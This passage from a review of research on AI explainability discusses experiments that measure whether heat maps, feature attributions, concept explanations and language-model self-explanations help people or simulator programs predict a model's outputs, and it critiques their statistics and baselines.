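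People who could predict the simple model were no better at noticing its mistakes. The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to this price than those who couldn't. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and this difference disappeared. In the fourth, it reappeared, except when a message warned participants that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the odd layout, and that people who had just predicted the model's price correctly may also have stuck to that number. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether people who predict a model well also make better decisions with it.

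### How people read an explanation

Participants who couldn't see the weights predicted a lower price for the three-bathroom apartment than the model gave, apparently because they assumed it would find the layout as odd as they did. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) starts from the same idea, that people expect an AI to decide as they would when they have no other information. According to the theory, people who see an explanation compare it with the one they would have given for each possible answer, then shift their prediction towards the answer whose explanation it resembles more.

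For an image and a heat map, the theory gives each possible class a weight:

weight of class = P(class before seeing the map) × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

"Similarity" measures how well the heat map matches the regions people would mark to justify that class, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The constant λ sets how fast belief falls as the match gets worse. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probability that a person will expect the AI to choose that class.

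Suppose someone sees a picture of a toaster with a feather-shaped object beside it, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI will answer "toaster" and a 20% chance that it will answer "quill". The heat map marks the feather-shaped object. The map's similarity to the region the person would mark is 0.3 for a toaster and 0.8 for a quill. With λ = 5, the weights are 0.8 × 0.030 = 0.024 for the toaster and 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.074 for the quill. The person now gives the quill a probability of 0.074/0.098, or about 75%.

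Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, 59 of which the AI got wrong. A control group of 41 people predicted the AI's answers without heat maps, and another 46 people predicted them with heat maps. Separate groups of 65 and 72 people marked the regions they thought mattered for each answer. The control group expected the AI to be right on 73% of the pictures, but it was right on only a third. The theory's predictions for individual pictures followed people's answers closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Part of that fit comes from the starting beliefs, which Yang and colleagues took from the control group's answers to the same pictures. But the full theory predicted the answers better than those beliefs alone.

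Heat maps improved people's predictions by about 14 points when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, heat maps made people's predictions less accurate by about 3 points, which could be due to chance. The theory explains this pattern, because people take a strange heat map as a sign that the AI made a mistake. That helps them when the AI is wrong, but it also makes them doubt a correct answer that the AI reached in a strange way. People did worse with the heat map on 33 of the 89 pictures.

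The average gain also depends on how many of the chosen cases the model gets wrong. It was 8 points here because the model got two-thirds of the pictures wrong. If the gain of 14 points on wrong outputs and the loss of 3 points on right ones stayed the same for a model that was right 90% of the time, the average would be 0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 3, a loss of about 1 point. Researchers should therefore report results separately for right and wrong outputs, so that readers can calculate the average for their own model.

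The theory covers heat maps on everyday pictures, where people already have an idea of what a good explanation looks like. Few people have such an idea for a table of chemical measurements. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that students used several strategies when the importance scores for such data didn't show which way each feature pushed the prediction. Some recalled earlier cases with similar values on the most important features. Others guessed the directions and added up the scores. A third group looked only at the scores and made up rules such as "if this feature matters more than that one, the answer is type 1", which miss part of what the model does because they ignore the features' values. Some students became confused and stopped using the explanations. The study had only 20 students, so it can't show how common each strategy is, but it shows that people can misread a faithful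 explanation.

### Why the gains are small

Bin Rawshan and colleagues complain that researchers have mostly guessed at why explanations fail, but together the experiments rule out some reasons. Poor explanations are part of the problem, since Baer and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they made the heat maps less correct. But better explanations wouldn't be enough, because most people still learned little when Arora and colleagues showed them the exact weights of a linear model, or when Baer and colleagues showed them perfectly correct heat maps.

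Short training isn't a convincing reason either. Arora's participants had 90 minutes and hundreds of trials, while Colin's gained more than 20 points on wolves and huskies after five examples. More training can shrink the gain from explanations, because people without them keep learning too. On the leaves, the advantage of plain gradients fell from 13 points after five examples to 4 points after 15, though with groups of 30, some of that drop may be due to chance.

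The difficulty of the task matters more, particularly whether the explanation contains what a person needs to predict new cases. Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps failed on the fox task because they show which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the map marks the ears of both species, people still don't know which ear shape leads the model to predict which species. Their finding that methods were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike supports this explanation. The evidence comes from only three tasks, so the idea is more promising than established.

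However, it fits the other experiments. The large effects came where people could see a short rule that describes much of what the model does. These rules were based on a snowy background, two weights, or a list of telling words. Most explanation methods describe one case at a time and leave people to work out the general rule. Nobody could do that from 16 or 20 cases for a model that combines hundreds of word weights.

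The experiments have too little statistical power to measure the remaining gains precisely. Hase and Bansal's intervals extend about 8 to 13 points on either side of the estimate, so for most methods they can't exclude a useful gain of 10 points. Arora's intervals are about half as wide and make a 10-point gain from LIME unlikely, but an experiment of that size would still often miss a 5-point gain. Judging from those intervals, an experiment would need about 60 people in each group, instead of Arora's 25, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain. Arora's study cost about $4,000, or $23 a person, so a group of 60 would cost roughly $1,400.

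## Experiments in which software stands in for the human predictor

Comparing ten explanation methods on six datasets would cost about $84,000, at about $1,400 for each group of 60 people. Researchers have therefore tried replacing the people with a simulator, a program that predicts the explained model's outputs. A simulator can work through thousands of cases cheaply, but it is a good substitute only if the same explanations help both it and people. A program can easily add up 500 weights, so it may benefit from an explanation that no person could use. Researchers can test a simulator directly by giving it and people the same explanations and checking whether the same methods help both. This test requires people, but if a program passed it convincingly, later comparisons could use the program alone.

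### A student that trains with explanations

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the explained model the teacher and the simulator the student. They compare the teacher to a university admissions committee. Someone who wants to predict the committee's decisions can study past applications and their outcomes, and should learn more if the committee gives a useful reason for each decision. A reason such as "We received far too many applications" would not help. The researchers took the idea from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who, as they read them, hold that explanations let others anticipate a person's future decisions.

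The experiment has three steps:

1. The teacher classifies a set of texts.
2. One student trains on the texts and the teacher's outputs. An identical student trains on the same material plus an explanation of each output.
3. Both students predict the teacher's outputs on new texts, without any explanations.

The simulation gain is the second student's accuracy minus the first student's. The third step prevents label leakage by showing students only the new text during the test. Suppose an explanation method highlights the first words of a text when the output is positive and the next few words when it is negative. A student who saw these highlights during the test could work out every answer from their position.

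Listing all the teacher's weights in the explanation would also be cheating, because the student could then copy the teacher exactly. Pruthi and colleagues therefore allow only explanations that people can read, such as highlighted words, and include students built differently from the teacher.

The students also needed a way to use the highlights. One training procedure pushes the student's attention weights towards the highlighted words. The other adds a second task of predicting which words the explanation highlights.

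The first trial used explanations from people, who had marked the passages in film reviews that supported their verdicts. After training on 600 reviews, a student that learned from these explanations through attention was right 81.5% of the time, compared with 75.5% for a student without them. Accuracy fell as the researchers randomly removed more of the marks, so the measure responds to explanation quality, at least in this simple sense.

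They then compared automatic methods on a BERT model that classified film reviews, with each method highlighting 10% of the words. The table shows how often two students matched the teacher. The BERT student learned through attention. The simpler student, an older kind of network without attention weights, learned through the second task.

| Highlights | BERT student, 1,000 reviews | BERT student, 2,000 reviews | Simpler student, 4,000 reviews | Simpler student, 8,000 reviews |
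|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 92.4 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Position code for the output | 82.8 | 88.3 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

Attention helped the BERT student most, and LIME did not help it at all. But LIME ranked first when Pruthi and colleagues scored the same methods with the two ERASER deletion tests.

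They conclude that the position code fails to beat the control, which is clearly true for the BERT student. But after 4,000 reviews, the simpler student gained about six points from the code and nearly five from random words. The gain from the code was not statistically significant, but it suggests that a second task can help a weak student even when the highlights are useless. Random highlights are therefore a fairer comparison than no highlights, and this student gained only about two points more from attention than from random highlights.

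The methods ranked in partly similar orders across different students and training procedures, with an average rank correlation of 0.52 (1 would mean identical orders). On a question-answering task, explanations helped less as the number of training examples grew, adding 7.9 points after 250 examples, 2.9 after 4,000 and nothing after 16,000. With enough examples, a student can apparently learn the same information without the explanations.

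Pruthi and colleagues also ran an experiment with 30 crowd workers in three groups. Each worker studied 40 reviews with highlights, then predicted the model's output on 20 reviews without highlights. The model had got half of those 20 wrong. Average accuracy was 75% with random highlights, 69% with attention and 68% with LIME, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Judging from the published p-values, the standard errors of these differences were about 4 to 7 points. The experiment was therefore too small to detect a benefit of 2.5 points, which is what the BERT student got from attention, and it doesn't show whether people and programs gain from the same methods.

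### Correcting for leaked answers

An explanation in words often concerns one case and may be of little help in predicting the next. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore let the simulator see the explanation during the test and afterwards correct for leakage, which occurs when an explanation reveals the answer. They don't treat leakage as a fault, because good explanations often do this. They estimate that human-written explanations revealed the answer about 85% of the time in a set of common-sense questions, and 97% of the time in a set of problems about whether one sentence follows from another.

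Their simulator is T5, a Google language model, which they trained to predict the explained model's outputs. It makes three predictions for each case: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the prediction from the explanation alone is correct. Each prediction scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong:

gain for a case = score with input and explanation − score with input alone

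LAS₁ = average gain over the leaking cases

LAS₀ = average gain over the other cases

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

In one case, the question was "When are people buying products more?" and the output to predict was "economic boom". The human-written explanation was "being able to use", which was also one of the wrong answer choices. The simulator was right without the explanation and wrong with it, so the gain was −1.

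Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak:

| Group | Cases | Right from input alone | Right with explanation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 54 | 90 | 0.40 |
| Not leaking | 10 | 5 | 4 | −0.10 |

The ordinary simulation gain is 0.94 − 0.59 = 0.35, but the leakage-adjusted score is (0.40 − 0.10)/2 = 0.15 because it gives the ten cases without leakage the same total weight as the other ninety.

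Pruthi and colleagues doubt that averaging the two groups solves the problem, and they seem to be right. If 99 of the 100 explanations merely restated the output, with the same gain of 0.40, the score would depend heavily on the one remaining explanation. It would be 0.70 if that explanation helped the simulator, 0.20 if it made no difference and −0.30 if it misled the simulator. If all 100 restated the output, the score would be undefined.

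The leaking group's results are also a weak measure of explanation quality. When the simulator can get the answer from the explanation alone, it will nearly always get it from the explanation and the input together. The average gain is then roughly the share of outputs that were hard to guess from the input, whatever else the explanation contains. Lucky guesses also put some non-leaking explanations in the leaking group, because with three possible answers a simulator that learned nothing from an explanation would still be right about a third of the time. Reporting LAS₀ and LAS₁ separately, with the number of cases in each, would be more informative, although a leakage rate of 97% would leave only 30 non-leaking cases in every thousand.

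### A separate program for each task

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) has the more modest aim of choosing which explanations are worth testing on people. Its method, SimEvals, trains a separate program for each combination of task and explanation. The program receives the material a participant would see and learns from examples to give the right answer. Its accuracy on new cases measures how much usable information that material contains.

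The researchers compared programs and people on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, with human results taken from Hase and Bansal. The second was to predict whether a model's output would rise if one feature rose. The third was to determine whether someone had damaged the training data by replacing some people's ages with the average age. For the second and third tasks, the researchers recruited 20 online workers per explanation. "GAM" is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its explanation is the contribution of each curve.

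| Task | Explanation | Program's accuracy (%) | People's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100 | 81.9 |
| | Anchor | 93.7 | 75.8 |
| | None | 88.7 | 70.7 |
| Predict the effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 |
| | GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 |
| | None | 60.3 | 48.6 |
| Detect damaged data | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 |
| | GAM | 100 | 64.4 |
| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
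| | Prediction only | 67.3 | 40.7 |

The second and third tasks are the best evidence that a program can predict which explanations will help people. LIME was far ahead on one and far behind on the other, for programs and people alike. The result on the second task also makes sense, because the sign of a feature's weight in LIME shows which way the output should move if the feature rises, but the sign of a SHAP score does not. Dana's income had a SHAP score of −8, yet a higher income would raise her credit score. Someone who took the minus sign to mean that more income would lower her credit score would predict the wrong direction, which may be why people with SHAP did slightly worse than chance.

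The forward simulation result is weaker support than it looks, because the program received explanations during the test, while Hase and Bansal's participants saw none in their forward test. With LIME, the program could add up the weights to recover the model's output, and it was almost perfect after 32 examples. The Hase and Bansal figures cited here also appear to combine forward and counterfactual tests, since they match the pooled results for tabular data.

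Chen and colleagues warn that a program's accuracy doesn't measure how useful an explanation is to people, and that small differences in accuracy may not carry over to people. In the second task, for example, programs did slightly better with SHAP or GAM than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. SimEvals is therefore most convincing as a way to rule methods out. If a program can't find the answer in an explanation after a thousand examples, most people probably won't either. But when a program reaches perfect accuracy with an explanation, people may reach only 67%.

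### Language models as simulators

A large language model can act as a simulator without training, because it can read examples and explanations in its prompt. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses such simulators to compare concept explanations, which break a model's internal activity into patterns and label each one, for example with the words that activate it most. In a model that guesses people's professions from short biographies, one pattern might have the label "dentistry, teeth".

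The simulator, usually GPT-4o-mini, first receives a description of the task and sometimes a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It then sees 20 texts with the model's outputs, with or without an explanation of each, and predicts the outputs for 20 new texts without explanations. Half of the texts in each set are ones the model got wrong. The researchers ran 24,560 settings for about $7, less than a third of what Arora and colleagues paid for each participant.

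Non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes a model's internal activity as a sum of patterns without subtracting any, ranked first overall. Sparse autoencoders and a third method came next. PCA and SVD, two standard techniques for compressing data, ranked lower than giving no explanation. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings on a smaller set of experiments.

These rankings depend on a change that Poché and colleagues made to the test. When GPT-4o-mini was given the real class names, explanations made no measurable difference, and they suspected that it was classifying the texts itself. So they replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", and explanations then gave a clear gain. They admit that there is no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order. The agreement between GPT and Gemini isn't proof either, since language models trained on similar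 text may behave similarly.

### Solving the task instead of simulating the model

The following year, Antonin Poché and other colleagues broadly reproduced the original ranking with Qwen-3.5-9B, a smaller language model, in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). They then added feature attributions, explanations in words, new datasets and three more simulators.

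They first found that, in tests with real class names, a simulator given the task description and class names but no examples or explanations scored above 0.7 on several datasets. This is surprisingly high because the explained model was wrong about half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the true class would score only 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator must also match at least 40% of the model's mistakes, since 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. Ambiguous texts probably mislead both programs in the same way. For example, both could mistake a surgeon's biography for a physician's if it reads like one.

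Explanations made little difference. Concept explanations generally added one to three points for three of the four simulators. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, usually did worse with explanations. Attributions gave a reliable gain only for Qwen, and explanations in words gave none for any simulator. Different prompts led to the same answer 77% to 90% of the time, even when one prompt contained only class names and the other contained examples and explanations.

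Some details make it hard to believe that the simulators were modelling the classifier:

- On one set of film reviews, simulators with only the class names gave the true class more than 90% of the time. With any of the prompts, they matched the explained model only about half the time.
- For the class "dentist", one method's main concept was a list of academic words such as "Professor", which counted against the class, while another's included "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods scored 0.712 on average on the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons.
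- An explicit instruction to reproduce the classifier's output, even when the simulator would disagree, generally lowered the scores.

Explanations helped most with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. Without explanations, simulators did worse on these emotions than on others, which left more room to improve.

Poché and colleagues call this the shortcut hypothesis. They note that the simulators may still have used the explanations, since a simulator can take one into account and reach the same answer. The explanations may also have contained little worth using. All the simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so a larger one might do better. But it might also be better at classifying the texts itself, which would make the problem worse.

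### Hidden names and a second kind of leak

*ConSim* hides class names, which stops the simulator from simply naming the true class. The second finding is that an explanation can then score well by helping the simulator work out what "Class_0" stands for.

To show this, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that contains nothing about how the model decides. Its one concept for each class is the class's name, so if the model's output is "surgeon", the explanation is "surgeon". When the simulator could see the real class names, this explanation's advantage over no explanation was only 0.002. When the names were hidden, it revealed that Class_0 means surgeon, and it beat every real method. Its average advantage was then 0.138 over no explanation and 0.022 over sparse autoencoders, the best of the real methods.

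The autoencoders' own advantage over no explanation was therefore about 0.116. Much of that could also come from revealing class names, because a concept labelled "Dentistry, teeth" shows which class is "dentist". Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't prevent this, since synonyms reveal them too.

In these experiments, the simulator never saw an explanation of a test text. Withholding explanations during the test, as Pruthi and colleagues do, prevents an explanation from revealing the output for the text it explains, but earlier explanations can still reveal what the labels mean.

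Poché and colleagues recommend that evaluators include many cases that the model gets wrong and choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve by itself. They also recommend adding a baseline that only leaks the labels, and distrusting any ranking in which that baseline ranks first. They advise using several simulators, preferably strong ones, reporting the results for each, and repeating the experiment often enough to give effect sizes as well as significance tests.

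The choice of task is probably the most important of these. Simulators scored 0.7 without learning anything about the model, even though half of the test cases were mistakes. A model like the bank's would be a better subject, because a simulator can't tell from general knowledge of lending which postcodes lower an applicant's score by six points.

### Fluent explanations and false reassurance

Language models can also stand in for people who must judge whether to rely on a prediction. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used them to test explanations in *Quality Without Usefulness*. In an earlier study, explanations produced in the same way had scored above 4 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

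The model being explained predicted a French household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned its SHAP scores into short texts and then acted as judges in five experiments, making 2,730 judgments in total. In most comparisons, the judges had the household's data and the SHAP scores whether or not they saw a text, so any difference should come from the text.

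The texts did not significantly improve accuracy in any experiment. When the judges had to estimate the size of the forecast's error, they were right 41.7% of the time without a text and 39.2% with one. When they had to predict how changing the data would affect the forecast, the figures were 53.3% and 57.9%. The intervals around these results are wide, so they don't rule out a modest benefit.

One experiment added a placebo, a text about a different week. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 with no text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence regardless of its content. The rise was clear for the right text (p = 0.002) but borderline for the placebo (p = 0.051). The difference between the two kinds of text was not significant, but that doesn't prove they have the same effect. In the first experiment,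 the texts raised confidence by only 0.11, which could be chance.

The result on faulty forecasts is stronger. The researchers altered the household's past consumption, making cold weeks too low and warm weeks too high, so that the forecasts became unreliable. The judges then had to say whether each forecast could be trusted:

| Forecasts | Accepted without a text | Accepted with a text |
|---|---|---|
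| From normal data | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| From altered data | 70.0% | 85.0% |

The judges flagged 30% of the unreliable forecasts when they saw no text and 15% when they saw one. The texts made them more likely to accept both good and bad forecasts, and the gap between their acceptance rates for the two shrank from 25 percentage points to about 13. The texts were faithful to the SHAP scores, which correctly described what the model had done with the altered data, but they presented forecasts based on absurd figures as if they were ordinary.

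No people took part. Lukassen and colleagues speculate that the harm could be greater with human readers, who may be more easily swayed by fluent writing. It could also be smaller, since someone who pays the electricity bill might notice that the January figures were far too low.

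## Experiments on predicting language models from explanations

A language model can give fluent reasons for its own answers. If those reasons reflect how it decides, a reader should be able to use them to predict its answer when the question changes slightly. Researchers have tested this since 2023, with conflicting results. In 2026, one paper found that self-explanations from Qwen3-8B, a small model, removed more than a quarter of the errors other programs made when predicting its answers, while another paper found that the same model's self-explanations did not help.

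### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, explaining that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. The explanation was sensible, but it would lead a reader to expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, and GPT-4 said it is not.

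The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write several related questions that the explanation seems to cover.
3. A person decides which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each new question. Questions without an implied answer drop out.
4. The model answers the remaining questions.

Two scores follow:

precision = share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the implied answer

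generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of remaining questions

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 0.83. An explanation about all meat covers more varied questions than one about pork, so it has higher generality.

On factual yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, and GPT-3.5's had 77%. When the models chose which of two replies to an online post people preferred, precision was about 92% for GPT-4 and about 86% for GPT-3.5. Writing the explanation before rather than after the answer made no clear difference.

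These figures are hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues did not test predictions made without explanations. The models answered 76% of the original factual questions correctly, on average. Unless the new questions were much harder, someone who knew the right answers and ignored the explanations might have predicted the models' answers with close to the reported average precision of 80%. The results look better on the preference task, where average precision was 89% and the models' accuracy was 67%. But GPT-4 made the predictions on that task in place of people, and it may simply have judged the replies as the explained models did.

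People also rated how correct and coherent the factual explanations were, but these ratings barely correlated with precision (about 0.02). Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to give explanations people like may not make the explanations more predictive. This seems likely, but the evidence is weaker than the near-zero correlation suggests. Each explanation's precision was estimated from about six questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.16, and that much noise could hide a modest relationship.

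ALMANACS, a benchmark that Mills, Su, Russell and Emmons released later in 2023, included the missing control. One language model predicted another's answers on twelve topics related to AI safety, with or without explanations. The explanations included attention scores and the model's own stated reasons. Averaged over the topics, no type of explanation led to better predictions than the control. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the studies are now useful mainly for their methods.

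### Seven ways to alter a question

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth used the same set of factual questions and measured predictions before and after the predictor saw an explanation. To test how much the result depends on the altered questions, they compared seven sets of them. Three language models wrote one set each, and the other four sets followed fixed recipes: replace a key term with a related one, change a word such as "all" to "some", add a background fact, or change an assumption in the question.

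Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language-model judge by about 31 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The weaker judge usually gained most on questions where a related term had replaced the key term. For the stronger judge, some of the largest gains came on questions where words such as "all" had been changed.

Part of these gains may come from judges answering more often. A judge first had to decide whether it could infer an answer. On the questions with an added fact, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time before it saw explanations, which is worse than a coin toss. This suggests that the score counts declining to answer as an error. If so, an explanation could raise the score just by leading the judge to guess.

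Accuracy improved much less for people than for the model judge. When 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be due to chance with 700 predictions in each round. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Hong and Roth count this as evidence that explanations help people too, but it is clearer that people became much more confident in predictions that were hardly more accurate. The model judge's predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time, so its larger gains are a poor guide to how much people improve.

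The volunteers' comments help explain the small gain. They predicted the model's answers well when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the next answer. For example, one volunteer read that mail carriers' work is safer than some other people's and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would class police officers' work as dangerous.

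### Altered inputs from real records

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made the most favourable case for self-explanations. They tested 18 language models released in 2025, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model chose between two answers to questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave, and explained every choice. Six of the seven datasets are public tables on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. The seventh consists of computer-generated dilemmas about which people a self-driving car should hit.

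The researchers matched each record in a table with another existing record that differed from it in at most two features, after sorting numbers such as age into ranges. This meant they didn't have to invent altered patients or employees. They took 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. A predictor saw a description of the first record, the model's answer to it and a description of the second record, and then predicted the model's answer to the second, both with and without the explanation. Five language models served as predictors, and most of the results are averages over all five.

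Because a predictor that is already accurate has less room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the simulation gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the earlier loan example, explanations raised a person's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.80. The normalised gain is (0.80 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.50, so the explanations removed half of the errors. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 would also give a normalised gain of 0.50. The measure is less reliable when the starting accuracy is high, because a chance error of 0.02 in the simple gain changes the normalised gain by 0.05 when accuracy starts at 0.60 and by 0.20 when it starts at 0.90.

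Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%. The table shows six of the models. All figures are in percent except the simple gain, which is in percentage points.

| Explained model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 10.3 | 35.6 |
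| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 10.8 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 9.6 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 8.1 | 28.4 |

In the Qwen family, larger models gave more useful explanations, but the small Gemma 3 4B had the highest score of all. Short explanations written for users helped predictors more than the Qwen models' full reasoning, which was about five times as long.

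The average normalised gain depended heavily on the subject. It was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on the driving dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men, although its explanation suggested it would drive on again.

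Explanations could also help predict a model's answers when those answers were wrong. They raised predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points when the model had reported high confidence in its answer and by 4.5 points when it had reported low confidence, even though the high-confidence answers were correct less often (57% versus 68%).

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after seeing it. This happened in 6% to 15% of cases for the models they list. The figure doesn't show how often explanations caused the errors, because some of the predictors would have been wrong without them. Counting the predictions that changed from right to wrong would give better evidence of harm.

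In the income task, highly misleading explanations were more common when the second person differed in education or occupation, but not when the difference was in sex, race or age. This is mildly reassuring for an auditor who worries that models hide discrimination, but it doesn't rule out individual cases. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed one income prediction when race and marital status changed, although its explanation had mentioned neither.

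Some errors are unavoidable because a model may give different answers to the same question. Even a predictor that always gave Qwen3-32B's most common answer to each question would reach a normalised gain of only 78%. Explanations achieved 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

### Explanations by the model and by outsiders

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whether or not it describes the model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question. The outside model had no information about how the first model had reached its answer. The table shows the normalised gains for the three strongest models in each family.

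| Family | Own explanation (%) | Outsider's explanation (%) | Outsider's gain as a share of own (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 88 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 92 |

In every family, the models' own explanations were better than outsiders' by 2 to 4 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some self-knowledge that outsiders lack. But outsiders' explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Another competent model could therefore have written most of what helped the predictors, by considering why anyone would give that answer.

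Some of the benefit may also come from making predictors less likely to expect a change in the model's answer when there is none. When the explained model gave the same answer to both descriptions, predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. A rule that always repeated the model's first answer would never make this mistake, so it would be a useful extra baseline.

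One example shows where the remaining advantage may come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude's combined low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five predictors were right when they had the model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

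### Surprising behaviour in ordinary use

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes and oddities in ordinary conversations, where there are more possible reasons for a model's behaviour than when it predicts whether a patient has heart disease. Their automatic procedure, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most from a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt to test possible causes, runs the model 30 more times after each edit, and compares how often the behaviour occurs. Each investigation involves 10 to 15 of these experiments and costs about $2.

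For example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function that produces random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although "max" did not set the maximum. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the model made this error in only one of 30 responses.

Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers count a claim as true if the measured change was 50 points or more, count it as false if the change was 15 or less, and discard cases in between. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought those edits were worth testing.

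Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B why they had behaved as they did. Five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to the far stronger Claude Opus 4.8, then judged the claims using either the conversation alone or the conversation and the explanation. The simulators did no better with the explanation.

The researchers then trained both models to explain themselves, using the findings of 21,780 investigations for the smaller model and 33,922 for the larger. Each training text named the causes of a behaviour and the edits that had revealed them. After this training, the explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models confidently named specific edits but were often wrong. Strong simulators could already judge many claims correctly from the conversation, so accepting a bad explanation was more likely to turn a correct judgement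 into a wrong one.

Training the models just to answer yes or no to the claims worked better. The researchers scored these answers by AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. Both trained models came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 on every set of claims. Learning to predict the effects of edits is apparently easier than learning to write an explanation that lets someone else predict them.

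Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B's behaviour, then trained both on data about Llama's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This makes the small advantage of 2 to 4 points that Mayne and colleagues found weak support for any general ability of models to observe themselves. It doesn't refute that advantage, because Mayne and colleagues compared explanations rather than trained predictors.

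### Tools that read a model's activations

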